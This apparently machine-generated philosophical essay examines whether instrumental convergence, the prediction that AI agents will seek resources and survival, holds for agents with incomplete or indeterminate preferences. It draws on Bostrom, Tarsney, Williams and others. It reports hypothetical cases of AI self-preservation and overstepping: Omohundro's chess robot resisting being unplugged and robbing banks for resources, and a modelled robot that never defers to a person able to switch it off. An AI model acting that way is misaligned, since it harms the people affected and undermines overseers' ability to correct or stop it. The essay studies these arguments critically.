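# Instrumental convergence for agents with incomplete or indeterminate preferences

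## The prediction of resource acquisition and the assumption of a complete ranking

Instrumental convergence is the claim that certain means, such as resources and survival, serve a very wide range of final goals (things an agent values for their own sake), so agents who want very different things are likely to pursue the same means. The claim comes from the study of artificial intelligence, where it supports the worry that machines with harmless-looking goals will compete with people for energy, matter and control. The standard arguments for it assume that each agent has one complete ranking of everything that could happen. Human preferences often don't form such a ranking, and a machine's may not either. How much of the prediction still holds when the ranking has gaps, or when there is no fact about which of several goals the agent has?

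### Two claims in one thesis

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that persist unless something explicitly counteracts them. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) applies the argument to a chess robot that values only winning games against good players. The robot can't win games if it is unplugged, so it has a reason to prevent anyone from unplugging it. It also has a reason to get more computing power to run its algorithms and more money to pay for chess books and tutors, if necessary by breaking into computers and robbing banks. The argument depends little on the goal being chess. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a 2008 talk, names space, time, free energy and matter as the basic resources and claims that more of them helps with almost any goal.

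Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) gave the thesis its name and the wording that its critics still quote. Bostrom wrote that some instrumental values are convergent because attaining them would raise the chances of the agent's goal being realised for a wide range of final goals and situations, which implies that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He listed five such values: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals intact, cognitive enhancement, better technology and resource acquisition. He argued for the last partly on the grounds that an agent with mature technology could turn matter and energy to almost any use. Once an agent could build a space probe that copies itself, it could also acquire a large part of the universe using only the resources needed for the first launch. Even an agent that cared only about one small region of space could use outside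 resources to compute better plans for that region and to defend it.

Bostrom's most extreme case is an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that they all meet the specification. Each check adds less confidence than the one before, but the agent keeps checking as long as using the resources has no downside for it and no other action would serve its goal better.

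Bostrom's wording combines two claims that Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, and Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, have since distinguished. In Thorstad's terms, *Goal Realization* is the claim that resources and the like would increase the chances of achieving a wide range of final goals, and *Goal Pursuit* is the claim that a wide range of agents would be likely to pursue them. Only Goal Pursuit is a prediction about behaviour, and it does not follow from Goal Realization. Gallow remarks that being a billionaire would help him achieve his ends, but he is not at all likely to try to become one because he values the wealth less than the time it would take. An agent that wants only to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible would defeat its own purpose by stopping to hoard resources on the way. Thorstad has many uses for money but would not rob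 a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and the welfare of others.

An agent therefore weighs the pursuit of resources, including its costs, its chances of failure and the other things the agent could be doing. Some formal versions of the thesis account for this. Rob Bensinger (2015), in *From the MIRI Blog*, describes a model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares in which capable agents nearly always extract resources from regions of the world that they do not care about, provided that the resources are worth more to them than the extraction costs. Gallow argues that anyone who expects these costs to be tiny for a superintelligent agent has already assumed something about its desires, because a cost is something an agent does not want. This seems right in general, but it has less force against Bostrom's probes. Launching a probe uses a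 little of the same resources that the probe secures in bulk, so an agent can compare the two whatever it plans to do with them, unless its goal counts against expansion as such.

Thorstad targets a stronger claim, that agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Gaps in an agent's preferences raise a problem earlier, at Goal Pursuit. Both sides of the debate usually assume that each agent has a single settled final goal, though the goal can differ between agents. Gallow represents an agent's desires by a function that assigns one real number to each way the world could be, and then asks what an agent would do if its function were picked by chance. Thorstad notes that many arguments from Goal Realization to Goal Pursuit treat agents as optimisers of goals, often as maximisers of expected utility. He says this may not be obvious, but sets the question aside.

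An agent with several goals can still have a complete ranking. In the 2008 talk, Omohundro imagined a robot that should play both chess and checkers and asked how it should weigh the two. His answer was a utility function, which puts both on one scale. A person who turns down the bank robbery may also have a firm view of how much money would outweigh how much unfairness. The assumption of a complete ranking fails only when the agent has no such rate of exchange between its goals.

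### Expected utility and completeness

An outcome is a way things could turn out, and a lottery is a probability distribution over outcomes. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, starts from a bet on a fair coin that pays £10 on heads and loses £4 on tails. Weighting each payoff by its chance gives an expected value of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−4) = £3. Expected utility theory does the same sum with utilities in place of pounds. A utility function *u* assigns each outcome a number for how desirable the agent finds it, and a lottery that yields outcomes x₁, …, xₙ with probabilities p₁, …, pₙ has the expected utility

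p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ).

An agent that maximises expected utility picks the option for which this sum is highest.

The numbers in a utility function come from the agent's preferences between lotteries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of a traveller who likes Cardiff best, Bangkok next and Amsterdam least. Suppose she is indifferent between a sure trip to Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has a utility of 0 and Cardiff 1, Bangkok must have a utility of 3/4. The end points are arbitrary, so Amsterdam could instead be 1 and Cardiff 5, which would make Bangkok 4 and represent her preferences equally well. Multiplying a utility function by a positive number, or adding a constant to it, does not change the preferences it represents.

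A utility function can represent an agent's preferences only if those preferences are transitive and complete. Transitivity means that an agent that finds A at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, also finds A at least as good as C. Completeness means that, for any two options, the agent either prefers one of them or is indifferent between them. When the set of options is finite, these two conditions are also sufficient for such a function to exist.

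Completeness is the more doubtful of the two as a requirement for rational agents. The encyclopedia's example is a choice between two more people learning to read and two more people living to sixty. It is far from clear that a reasonable person must be able to rank one above the other or judge them exactly equal. The economist Robert Aumann's *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962) develops a theory parallel to the classic one of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, but without this condition.

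The difference between two ways of lacking a preference, indifference and a preferential gap, is central here. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, illustrates it with ice cream. You might have no preference between pistachio and mint, and none between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, yet prefer mint with chips to plain mint. If you were indifferent between pistachio and mint, adding the chips would make you prefer the mint, because any improvement to either option turns indifference into a preference. Your lack of preference is instead a preferential gap, which means that it survives some improvement or worsening of one of the options. An agent has incomplete preferences if it has at least one such gap. A gap need not survive every change. For example, Thornley would choose the pistachio if the mint had raisins in it.

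No single real-valued function can represent this trio. Suppose that *u* did, with higher utility for preferred options and equal utility where there is no preference. Then

u(pistachio) = u(mint), and u(pistachio) = u(mint with chips).

It follows that u(mint) = u(mint with chips). But you prefer the chips, which requires u(mint with chips) > u(mint), a contradiction. No other choice of numbers would help, because two real numbers are either equal or one is greater, while a gap is neither indifference nor preference. A set of utility functions can represent gaps. In *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok prove that a possibly incomplete preference relation over lotteries has such a representation if it satisfies the other standard axioms and the prizes meet a technical condition, which any finite list of prizes does.

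Gaps can show up in what an agent does if preference is defined through patterns of choice, as Thornley defines it. On his definition, an agent prefers X to Y if it would always take X when offered the two, and lacks a preference if it would pick at random. If preference were nothing more than choice, completeness would follow automatically, because a customer faced with two tubs takes one of them. Suppose the customer picks at random between pistachio and mint, and also between pistachio and mint with chips, but always takes mint with chips over plain mint. An observer could record all three patterns, and together they reveal a gap.

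A person who hesitates between options may still have a complete ranking that they have not yet worked out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* distinguishes this kind of incompleteness, which has exactly one resolution, from kinds that have several possible resolutions or none. An agent of the first kind still has a single utility function, but no single function can represent the preferences of the others.

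Omohundro gave a reason in his talk to expect that an advanced machine would have no gaps in its preferences. He argued that an agent that does not behave as if it maximised expected utility is open to exploitation, meaning that it can lose resources without any benefit that it would itself count as compensation, and that a system able to redesign itself would remove this weakness. His example was someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis, and so spends time and energy driving in circles. Those preferences are intransitive, but the ice-cream eater's preferences contain no circle, so a further argument is needed to show that gaps also lead to losses. *AI prediction case study 5* adds that the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem does not directly imply that an AI would be driven to become an expected-utility maximiser. Bales suspects that the exploitation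 argument extends to completeness, at least for predicting how such systems behave, while Thornley replies that an agent can keep its gaps and avoid the losses by making a plan and sticking to it.

Gaps in preference already make a difference to Bostrom's paperclip counter. In a complete ranking, a free resource that is even slightly useful breaks any tie in favour of acquiring it, which is why the agent always chooses another round of checking when no other option is better. But if there is a gap between checking and some quite different activity open to the agent, a slight improvement to the checking can still leave the agent with no preference between them.

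### A machine that makes paperclips or staples

A machine that bends wire could have dispositions, meaning everything it does and would do in other circumstances, that fit two final goals, making paperclips and making staples. Perhaps it values both products but has no rate of exchange between them, or there may be no fact about which of the two goals it has. Either way, each goal has its own utility function, and both functions are admissible, meaning that neither conflicts with the machine's definite preferences. The machine has three options. The numbers are made up for illustration and already account for each option's drawbacks.

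| Option | What the machine does | Utility if the goal is paperclips | Utility if the goal is staples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | Carries on with its present plant and supplies | 10 | 6 |
| Acquire | Obtains more wire and electricity | 14 | 9 |
| Tilt | Converts staple presses into paperclip presses | 20 | 4 |

The options are Stay (10, 6), Acquire (14, 9) and Tilt (20, 4), where the first number is the utility on the paperclip reading and the second is that on the staple reading. Each option's result is certain, so its expected utility equals its utility. Acquire is better than Stay on both readings, since wire and electricity can be used to make either product. Tilt is much better than Stay on the paperclip reading but worse on the staple reading.

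The machine would be easy to predict if it had a single settled goal. A pure paperclip maker would choose Tilt, and a pure staple maker would choose Acquire. Even these two agents show the difference between Goal Realization and Goal Pursuit. More wire would help both of them, but only the staple maker pursues it, because Tilt serves the paperclip maker's goal better.

The machine with two readings is a harder case. Suppose that it definitely prefers one option to another only when both readings rank them that way. It then prefers Acquire to Stay, but it has no preference between Tilt and either of them, because the readings rank Tilt and Stay in opposite orders, and likewise Tilt and Acquire. Tilt corresponds to the pistachio in the ice-cream example, Stay to the plain mint and Acquire to the mint with chips. Acquire is better than Stay on both readings, but the machine still does not prefer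 it to Tilt.

Adding up the columns does not resolve the deadlock, because the unit of each scale is a free choice, as it was with the holidays. The totals are 16 for Stay, 23 for Acquire and 24 for Tilt, so Tilt wins narrowly. If we double every number in the staple column, the staple reading still ranks all options and lotteries exactly as before, but the totals become 22 for Stay, 32 for Acquire and 28 for Tilt. Acquire now wins, although the machine has not changed. The same difficulty arises between two people. Two travellers may rank Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff, and all lotteries over them, in the same way, though one would love to visit Cardiff and the other considers it the least bad of three poor options. Their preferences alone do not reveal which traveller is which. The paperclip and staple scales are therefore not comparable unless something makes them so. A designer's instruction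 that one paperclip counts for as much as two staples might make them comparable, if the machine's dispositions really followed it, but then the machine would have a rate of exchange and its two readings would become one.

An observer who knows the table, and knows that nothing makes the scales comparable, has a stronger case for Goal Realization than Bostrom's thesis requires, since the extra wire would help on every reading the machine's dispositions allow. This doesn't establish Goal Pursuit, which depends on whether the observer can predict which of the three options the machine will take.

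## Unknown goals and indeterminate goals

The wire-bending machine's table has one column for paperclips and one for staples. These columns fit four different situations, and an observer should not expect the machine to behave the same way in all of them.

The machine may have a single settled goal that the observer does not know. For example, an engineer who takes over the plant without a manual would not yet know whether the machine values paperclips or staples.

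Alternatively, the machine may be unsure what it should want. Suppose its makers designed it to produce whatever the plant's owner values, but it has not yet learned which product that is. The machine is certain of its own final goal, which is to serve the owner. The columns then describe two hypotheses about what the owner values, and the machine can assign each a probability.

A machine can have a preferential gap without being ignorant of anything. It values both products but has no rate of exchange between them, and it is a fact that it prefers neither Tilt nor Stay to the other and is not indifferent between them.

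Lastly, the machine's goal may be indeterminate. Its circuits, history and dispositions fit the paperclip goal and the staple goal equally well, and no further fact makes one of them its goal. The engineer could know everything about the machine and still be unable to say which goal it has.

The same pair of utility functions describes both a gap in a machine's preferences and an indeterminate goal, so the two are easy to confuse. The sentence "The machine prefers Tilt to Stay, or it prefers Stay to Tilt" is false if the machine has a gap, because it then has neither preference. If its goal is indeterminate, the sentence is true whichever goal we fill in, since a paperclip maker prefers Tilt and a staple maker prefers Stay.

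### Truth on every reading

Supervaluation counts a statement as determinately true only if it is true on every admissible way of making its vague terms precise. This allows "A or B" to be true even when neither A nor B is determinately true. Bas van Fraassen introduced the technique in 1966, Kit Fine applied it to vague language in 1975, and Williams (2014) builds a theory of choice on it in *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy*.

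On a strip of colour patches that runs from red to orange, the line between red and not red could be drawn in many places. Williams calls each way of drawing it a sharpening. The facts rule out some sharpenings, such as any that counts one patch as red and a redder patch as not red, but many remain. A statement is determinately true if it is true on all the remaining sharpenings, determinately false if it is false on all of them, and indeterminate otherwise. "There is a last red patch on the strip" is determinately true because every sharpening puts the line somewhere, but no particular patch is determinately the last red one, because the sharpenings put the line in different places.

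The sharpenings here are the utility functions in the machine's admissible set. Of the machine's three options, Tilt is best on the paperclip reading and Acquire is best on the staple reading, so "Tilt is best" and "Acquire is best" are both indeterminate. No option is determinately best, but "either Tilt or Acquire is best" is determinately true because it is true on both readings. Acquire is also determinately better than Stay.

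Some philosophers object that an "or" statement can't be true unless one of its halves is. Supervaluation gives up that principle but keeps classical logic, since anything true by logic alone is true on every sharpening.

### Broome's argument that gaps are vagueness

Philosophers disagree about whether definite gaps exist. In *Is incommensurability vagueness?*, Broome (1997) considers pairs of things where neither is better and the two are not equally good. His argument implies that wherever such comparisons have vague boundaries, the apparent gap is vagueness about which thing is better.

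Broome compares one fixed option with a continuous chain of others. In one of his examples, the fixed option is an adventurous career and the chain is a series of secure careers that differ only in salary. The secure career is better at the top of the chain and worse at the bottom, and there may be a zone in the middle where the comparison has no determinate answer. Piggins and Salles (2007) use the same device for one person's preferences between two job candidates. For the machine, we can hold Tilt fixed at (20, 4) and improve Stay by degrees, with each load of wire and electricity adding 2 on the paperclip reading and 1.5 on the staple reading. Two loads turn Stay into Acquire. With more than five loads, the improved Stay beats Tilt on both readings. If we remove a load and a half from Stay, it falls to (7, 3.75), and Tilt is better on both. In between, Tilt is better on the paperclip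 reading and Stay is better on the staple reading.

On one account, the middle zone is a definite gap, where it is false that the improved Stay is better than Tilt and also false that Tilt is better. On the other, the zone is vague, and both claims are neither true nor false. Broome's argument relies on what he calls the collapsing principle: if it is false that *y* is better than *x*, and not false that *x* is better than *y*, then *x* is better than *y*. Suppose that the middle zone is a definite gap with a blurred upper edge, so that at around five loads it is neither true nor false that the improved Stay is better. At that point it is plainly false that Tilt is better. By the principle, the improved Stay is then better, which contradicts the assumption that the edge is blurred. A zone of definite gaps must therefore have sharp edges. In the career example, there would have to be an exact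 salary at which the secure job became better. If that is hard to believe, the whole zone must be vague.

Broome defends the principle with a story about Canberra, where each new suburb takes the name of the greatest Australian who does not yet have one. Suppose the candidates are Exe and Wye. If Wye is definitely not greater than Exe, but it is not false that Exe is greater than Wye, the suburb should obviously take Exe's name. He thinks this could not be obvious unless Exe were greater.

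The main rival view is Ruth Chang's. In *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), she argues that two things can be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. On this view, a gap is a definite fact about how two things compare. Chang also argues that hard choices do not feel like borderline cases. We can settle by stipulation whether a man with thinning hair counts as bald, but stipulating that one career is better seems to leave the question open. Williams replies in *Indeterminacy, Angst and Conflicting Values* that the features Chang finds in hard choices also appear in decisions that involve indeterminacy but no conflict of values.

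Philosophers have proposed many counterexamples to the collapsing principle. Rabinowicz's *Incommensurability and vagueness* (2009) gives a formal model in which vagueness coexists with several kinds of incommensurability. Herlitz and Andersson (2018) propose a weaker version of the principle to avoid the most common type of counterexample. Elson's *Incommensurability as Vagueness* defends Broome's conclusion without using the principle.

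The case against definite gaps is weak, at least for machines. A programmer could write both utility functions into the machine and have it register a preference only when they agree. The gap would then have a perfectly sharp edge at five loads, and Broome's argument does not count against sharp edges. Blurred edges are more likely in a system that acquired its dispositions through training, where it may be hard to tell whether a missing preference is a gap or an unsettled fact.

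### Predictions for Stay and Tilt

Suppose a machine must choose between Stay (10, 6) and Tilt (20, 4), where the first number is paperclip utility and the second is staple utility. An engineer who thinks the machine is equally likely to be a paperclip maker or a staple maker expects it to choose Tilt with probability 1/2, because only a paperclip maker would. If the machine is instead unsure which of the two goals its owner has, gives them the same even odds, and has a common scale for the two utilities, it averages them and gets 12 for Tilt and 8 for Stay, so it always chooses Tilt. It would choose Stay only if each unit of staple utility counted for more than five units of paperclip utility.

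We can't do such a calculation for a gap or an indeterminate goal. The machine has no definite preference between Stay and Tilt, so we can't infer anything about its behaviour until we add a rule for how it chooses without one.

| Situation | Stay or Tilt? | Stay or Acquire? |
|---|---|---|
| Observer gives even odds to two settled goals | Tilt with probability 1/2 | Acquire |
| Machine gives even odds to two goals its owner may have, and averages | Tilt, by 12 to 8 | Acquire, by 11.5 to 8 |
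| Machine has a preferential gap | No prediction without a further rule | Acquire |
| Machine's goal is indeterminate | No prediction without a further rule | Acquire |

Acquire (14, 9) beats Stay in all four situations, so an observer can predict the resource gain without knowing which situation the machine is in. If the machine's preferences have a gap or its goal is indeterminate, the prediction assumes that the machine will not take an option when another is better on every reading. This is a much weaker assumption than that the machine maximises a single utility function.

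### Choosing when no fact settles the goal

Williams develops his rules for such choices through a case adapted from the philosopher Peter van Inwagen. Alpha is about to enter a cabinet that will alter him so much that it is indeterminate whether Omega, the person who comes out, is still Alpha. A broker offers an investment that costs Alpha about 100 dollars now and pays Omega thousands. Alpha cares only about himself, and his alternative is to spend the money on a last party. Investing is worth +100 if he is Omega and −100 if he is not, while refusing is worth +10 and −90 respectively. If the cabinet instead had a 50 per cent chance of destroying Alpha, he could average the two values of each option, getting 0 for investing and −40 for refusing, and he should invest. But when it is indeterminate whether he survives, he has no probabilities to use in averaging the values.

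Williams asks how Alpha would act if he faced the same choice many times, with his memory wiped in between. He might always invest, never invest, invest only when the prize is large enough, or invest on some occasions and not on others. Williams looks for a theory that would make the last pattern rational. He starts with a rule that he takes from Brian Weatherson and calls Caprice, which permits an act if and only if it is best on at least one sharpening (also known as E-admissibility). Caprice allows Alpha to vary his choice, but it also allows him to invest every time. Williams therefore adds a second rule, Randomize, under which the chance of each act equals the share of sharpenings on which it is best.

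If the machine's two readings have equal weight, Randomize gives Tilt a chance of 1/2 against Stay. The engineer's probability was also 1/2, but it reflected her ignorance of the machine's goal, whereas this one describes how the machine chooses. She could check which case she is in by restoring the machine to the same state and repeating the choice. A machine with one settled goal would choose the same way every time, while a machine that follows Randomize would choose Tilt in about half the trials. However, the test would not distinguish an indeterminate goal from a preferential gap. Thornley defines lacking a preference as choosing at random, so by his definition a machine that follows Randomize has a gap.

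The engineer must reset the machine between trials because Williams does not let an agent switch freely between sharpenings. After each act, the agent rules out the sharpenings on which that act was not best and chooses only from those that remain. Without this restriction, Alpha might invest and then sell the investment back at a loss, which would leave him worse off whether or not he is Omega. Under the restriction, a machine that has chosen Tilt over Stay will act as a paperclip maker from then on. Without a reset, its later behaviour may look just like that of an agent whose goal was determinate from the start.

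Adam Elga found a case in which the randomising machine would seem to refuse a free resource. Suppose someone offers the machine a little wire, worth 0.5 on either reading, if it waits five minutes before choosing between Stay and Tilt. The machine knows that it will then choose at random, so on the paperclip reading waiting is worth 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 = 15.5, which is less than the 20 from choosing Tilt now. On the staple reading, waiting is worth 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 = 5.5, which is less than the 6 from choosing Stay now. Waiting is not the best option on either reading, even though the machine could wait, take the wire and then do whatever it would have done anyway.

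Williams agrees that the agent should wait and offers several ways to get this result. In one of them, each sharpening comes with a plan for the whole sequence. The paperclip plan is to wait and then take Tilt, for 20.5, and the staple plan is to wait and then take Stay, for 6.5. Both plans begin with waiting, so the machine waits. In *Time-Slice Epistemology and Action Under Indeterminacy*, Moss objects to Williams's theory and denies that rationality includes any basic requirements on how an agent's states fit together over time. If she is right, an observer can't assume that the machine will coordinate its choices this way just because it is rational.

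Rinard (2015), in *A Decision Theory for Imprecise Probabilities*, applies supervaluation to permissibility. Her theory concerns agents whose beliefs correspond to a set of probability functions, but its structure carries over to a set of utility functions. An act is determinately permissible if it is permissible on every function in the set, and determinately impermissible if it is impermissible on every one. If the functions disagree, its permissibility is indeterminate. Caprice would permit the machine to take either Tilt or Stay, whereas on Rinard's view there is no fact about whether it may take Tilt or whether it may take Stay. When Acquire is also available, Stay becomes determinately impermissible, because it is best on neither reading.

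Bradley (2019), in *A Counterexample to Three Imprecise Decision Theories*, shows how this view handles a pair of bets. The first loses 10 if some unknown proposition is true and wins 15 if it is false, and the second does the reverse. Taking both guarantees a gain of 5. For each bet, it is indeterminate whether an agent may refuse it, but refusing both, and so forgoing the sure gain, is determinately impermissible because no probability function favours it.

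Bradley's own objection uses an urn with 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and would also rather bet on "not red" than on "not blue". Both times, they avoid the bet with unknown odds. No single probability function supports both preferences, because the first requires red to be more likely than blue and the second requires the opposite. Rinard's theory therefore makes this pair of choices determinately impermissible, although people have often made these choices in experiments. Karge (2021) modifies the supervaluational theory to allow them. The objection matters more for prediction than for rationality, because an agent may consistently avoid options of unclear value even if a theory of rational choice forbids it.

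### What evidence can settle

The engineer who does not know the machine's goal can learn it by observation. If the machine has one settled goal and she sees it choose Tilt over Stay without error, she can go from even odds to certainty that it values paperclips. The machine that is unsure about its owner can ask. But if there is no fact about which goal a machine has, no observation can reveal it. Williams's *Indeterminate Oughts* similarly distinguishes between not knowing what one ought to do and there being no settled answer. Evidence can still show an observer which kind of case she faces, as the repeated trials would. Later training might also give the machine a definite goal, but this would change its goal rather than reveal one it already had.

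*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) studies a machine that looks for this kind of evidence about a person. In the paper's model, a robot tries to maximise a person's utility but has to learn it from a record of the person's choices. The robot can carry out a new action, do nothing, or defer to the person, who then either approves the action or switches the robot off.

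In the first case, the person has a single utility function. If the person chooses without error and the robot is uncertain about the function, deferring is always optimal. If the person makes errors and the robot has no uncertainty, deferring is never optimal, since the person might veto an action that the robot knows to be good. When there are both errors and uncertainty, whether deferring is optimal depends on how large each is. In 1,000 simulated games, a robot that relied on a single best estimate of the person's utility never deferred.

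Gaps in a person's preferences can affect whether a robot defers to her. Benavoli and colleagues consider someone who has two utility functions but must always name a preferred option, as people usually must when they supply training data for language models. They suppose that she combines the two functions with a weight that varies slightly between choices. Her changes of mind look like errors to the robot, and a robot with no uncertainty will then refuse to defer to her even though she has made no mistake.

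The wire-bending machine's table shows that forced choices can be misleading. Someone who valued the products as in the two columns would choose Tilt over Stay whenever her weight on paperclips was above 1/6. If her weights stayed close to 1/2, she would choose Tilt every time, and the robot would see no sign of a gap. If her weight on paperclips varied around 1/6, she would sometimes choose Tilt and sometimes Stay, and the robot would take her for a poor judge of her own interests.

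Benavoli and colleagues' remedy is to let people report that two options are incomparable. They prove that no other action then dominates deferring, provided that the person chooses without error. For an uncertain robot, this is weaker than the result for a person with a single utility function, where deferring was always optimal, although they regard the two results as essentially the same. Because the new theorem rules out only actions that are definitely better than deferring, it leaves open what the robot will do. If the person has no rate of exchange for comparing the options, asking her can reveal only that gap.

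### Goals read off behaviour

So far the admissible readings have been given in advance. But according to interpretationism, an influential view of the mind, an agent's goals are just whatever best makes sense of its behaviour. Donald Davidson held that an interpreter must attribute beliefs and desires together, in a way that makes the agent largely rational. David Lewis asked which assignment of beliefs and desires best fits all the physical facts about a person, and Daniel Dennett held that a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them to it reliably predicts what it does. Interpretationism makes indeterminate goals easy to understand, since two assignments may fit the behaviour equally well. It may also make the prediction about Acquire circular.

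Suppose the machine is offered Acquire but chooses Stay. Both readings ranked Acquire higher, so the choice is evidence against both. An interpreter might now propose that the machine wants to make paperclips in a small plant, a goal that extra wire and electricity would not serve. Acquire is then no longer better on every admissible reading, so the choice is consistent with the claim that agents take gains favoured by all admissible readings. If the interpreter can always find a new reading that fits the machine's choice, the claim is compatible with anything the machine might do.

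Williams's theory also uses acts to eliminate sharpenings, but it does not have this problem, because the sharpenings in Alpha's case come from the indeterminacy of personal identity, independently of what Alpha does. An act that is best on some sharpenings eliminates the others, while an act that is best on none of them is a mistake and does not create a new sharpening. An interpretationist who treats behaviour as the only source of readings has no set of readings that is fixed independently of behaviour.

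The interpretationist's best reply is that the correct interpretation of an agent depends on the whole pattern of its behaviour, and an observer only ever sees part of that pattern. If "behaviour" includes everything the machine would do in any circumstances, then its response to Acquire is already among the facts that determine its goals, and the claim is close to trivial. But the engineer has only seen the machine mend its presses, reject rusty wire and haggle over electricity bills. Her interpretations of this behaviour imply something about how the machine will respond to an offer she has not yet seen it receive, and that implication could be false. Similarly, some curve passes through any set of points, but a curve fitted to last year's data can still be wrong about this year's.

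On this reply, one refusal need not rule out the readings, because the machine might have believed that the wire was defective or might have malfunctioned. If the engineer does switch to the small-plant reading, she must also expect the machine to turn down a second building. An interpreter who adds a new exception after every refusal ends up with a list of past behaviour that predicts nothing. Dennett's test would then count against attributing goals to the machine at all.

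The same reasoning applies to the choice between Stay and Tilt. If the machine took Tilt in every trial, this would be evidence that it had been a paperclip maker all along, unless something else explained the habit, such as a rule to take the last option listed. The machine's goal can therefore remain indeterminate between paperclips and staples only if its choices do not consistently favour one product, or if something other than a goal explains why they do.

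The reply gives the prediction content, but the prediction then depends heavily on the evidence for the readings. If nobody has ever offered the machine extra resources, "make paperclips" and "make paperclips in a small plant" fit its record equally well. The engineer can exclude the small-plant reading only because it is less simple, or because machines built in this way rarely have such goals. If she can't exclude it, she has to allow for a reading that ranks Stay above Acquire, and she loses the agreement among readings that her prediction depends on.

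## When a resource gain is better on every admissible utility function

Acquire beats Stay on both of the machine's readings only because we chose the numbers that way. To predict what a real machine will do, an observer needs a reason to expect that resources will help on every admissible reading, including those she hasn't thought of. Tarsney (2025) gives such a reason in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, where he proves that some gains in power are better for every utility function except those that rate all outcomes the same.

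### Menus of lotteries

Tarsney represents an agent's situation as a decision tree. At some points the agent chooses which branch to follow, and at others chance determines the branch, with fixed probabilities. Every path ends in one of a finite set of at least three outcomes. A strategy specifies what the agent will do at each choice it might face, which can include choosing at random. The tree and the strategy together fix the probability of each outcome, so every strategy yields a lottery. We can call the set of lotteries that an agent could obtain from some point in the tree the agent's menu at that point.

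An agent choosing between two branches is choosing between two smaller trees, or subtrees, each with its own menu. An agent with utility function *u* values a subtree *t* at u(t), the expected utility of the best lottery on that subtree's menu, and takes the branch with the higher value. In this setting, wire and electricity have no value of their own and matter only if they add lotteries to the menu.

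Suppose the wire-bending machine can end the week with a crate of paperclips, a crate of staples or an empty crate. In its present plant, it can aim for any one of these, with a 0.5 chance of getting it and a 0.25 chance of getting each of the others. With more wire and electricity, those chances would be 0.8 and 0.1. In either case, it can also pick its aim at random.

| What the machine wants | Utility of paperclips, staples, empty crate | Value of present plant | Value of larger plant |
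|---|---|---|---|
| Paperclips only | 1, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Staples only | 0, 1, 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Either product | 1, 1, 0 | 0.75 | 0.9 |
| An empty crate | 0, 0, 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

Tarsney's Proposition 1 covers any case where one menu contains everything on another. The larger menu is then never worse, whatever the agent's utility function, because the best lottery on the smaller menu is also on the larger one.

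A larger menu may be no better on some admissible utility functions, though. Suppose a supplier offers the machine a tool that raises its chance of paperclips to 0.8 when it aims for them and changes nothing else. The new menu contains the old one. Its value rises from 0.5 to 0.8 on the paperclip reading but stays at 0.5 on the staple reading. A unanimous gain requires higher expected utility on every admissible function, so this is not one. Even a tiny charge for the tool would make the offer worse than no tool on the staple reading. Tarsney shows that whenever one menu strictly contains another, the larger menu is better on at least one utility function, but that function might not be in the agent's admissible set.

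Proposition 2 uses the stronger condition that the smaller menu lies in the interior of the larger one. This means that if we slightly change the probabilities of any lottery on the smaller menu, in any direction, the result is still on the larger menu. The larger plant satisfies this condition because every lottery on the present plant's menu gives each outcome a chance of at least 1/4, and the larger plant's menu contains every lottery that gives each outcome a chance of at least 0.1.

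The proof has three steps. Take any utility function that does not rate all outcomes equally, and let *l* be the best lottery on the smaller menu by that function. Next, move a small probability ε from an outcome with lower utility to one with higher utility. This raises the expected utility of *l* by

ε × (higher utility − lower utility),

which is more than zero. Finally, if ε is small enough, the improved lottery is on the larger menu, because *l* was in that menu's interior. The larger menu therefore contains something strictly better than anything on the smaller one. Tarsney excludes only the uniform functions, which rate every outcome the same, on the grounds that a system with such a function has in effect no goals.

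Tarsney uses these results to partly vindicate several of the usual convergent means. A destroyed agent has only one lottery left, the one that follows from doing nothing. If it survived, it could still do nothing, so its menu would include that lottery and usually others. Free information never shrinks a menu either, because the agent can ignore what it learns. The argument for resources is the most tenuous, as Tarsney acknowledges, because it assumes that they make the agent better at achieving any end. In our example, we had to assume that extra wire and electricity would improve the machine's chance of producing an empty crate.

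Tarsney concedes that real options will rarely if ever satisfy either condition exactly, because most choices close off some possibilities while opening others. The interior condition also excludes any position from which the agent can be certain of avoiding some outcome. If a lottery gives an outcome zero probability, we can't lower that probability, so the lottery is not in the interior of any menu. The original Stay and Acquire, whose results are certain, therefore do not satisfy the condition.

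But a gain can be unanimous without meeting this condition. Tarsney needs a condition this strong because he wants a result that holds for every non-uniform utility function, which suits an observer who knows nothing about the agent's goals. An observer who knows that only the paperclip and staple functions are admissible only has to compare 14 with 10 and 9 with 6.

### From random goals to admissible goals

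Tarsney assumes that his agent maximises the expectation of one utility function, so its preferences are complete in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's sense. He calls this assumption substantive, and he is sceptical of the argument that enough optimisation would turn any agent into an expected-utility maximiser. He does not discuss agents with preferential gaps. When he calls power incomplete, he means that his definitions of power leave many pairs of situations unranked, even though the agent ranks them all.

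His official results are about an agent with a randomly drawn utility function. He calls a kind of power "absolutely" convergent if such an agent would choose more of it with probability 1, and he proves that this holds for menus related as in Proposition 2.

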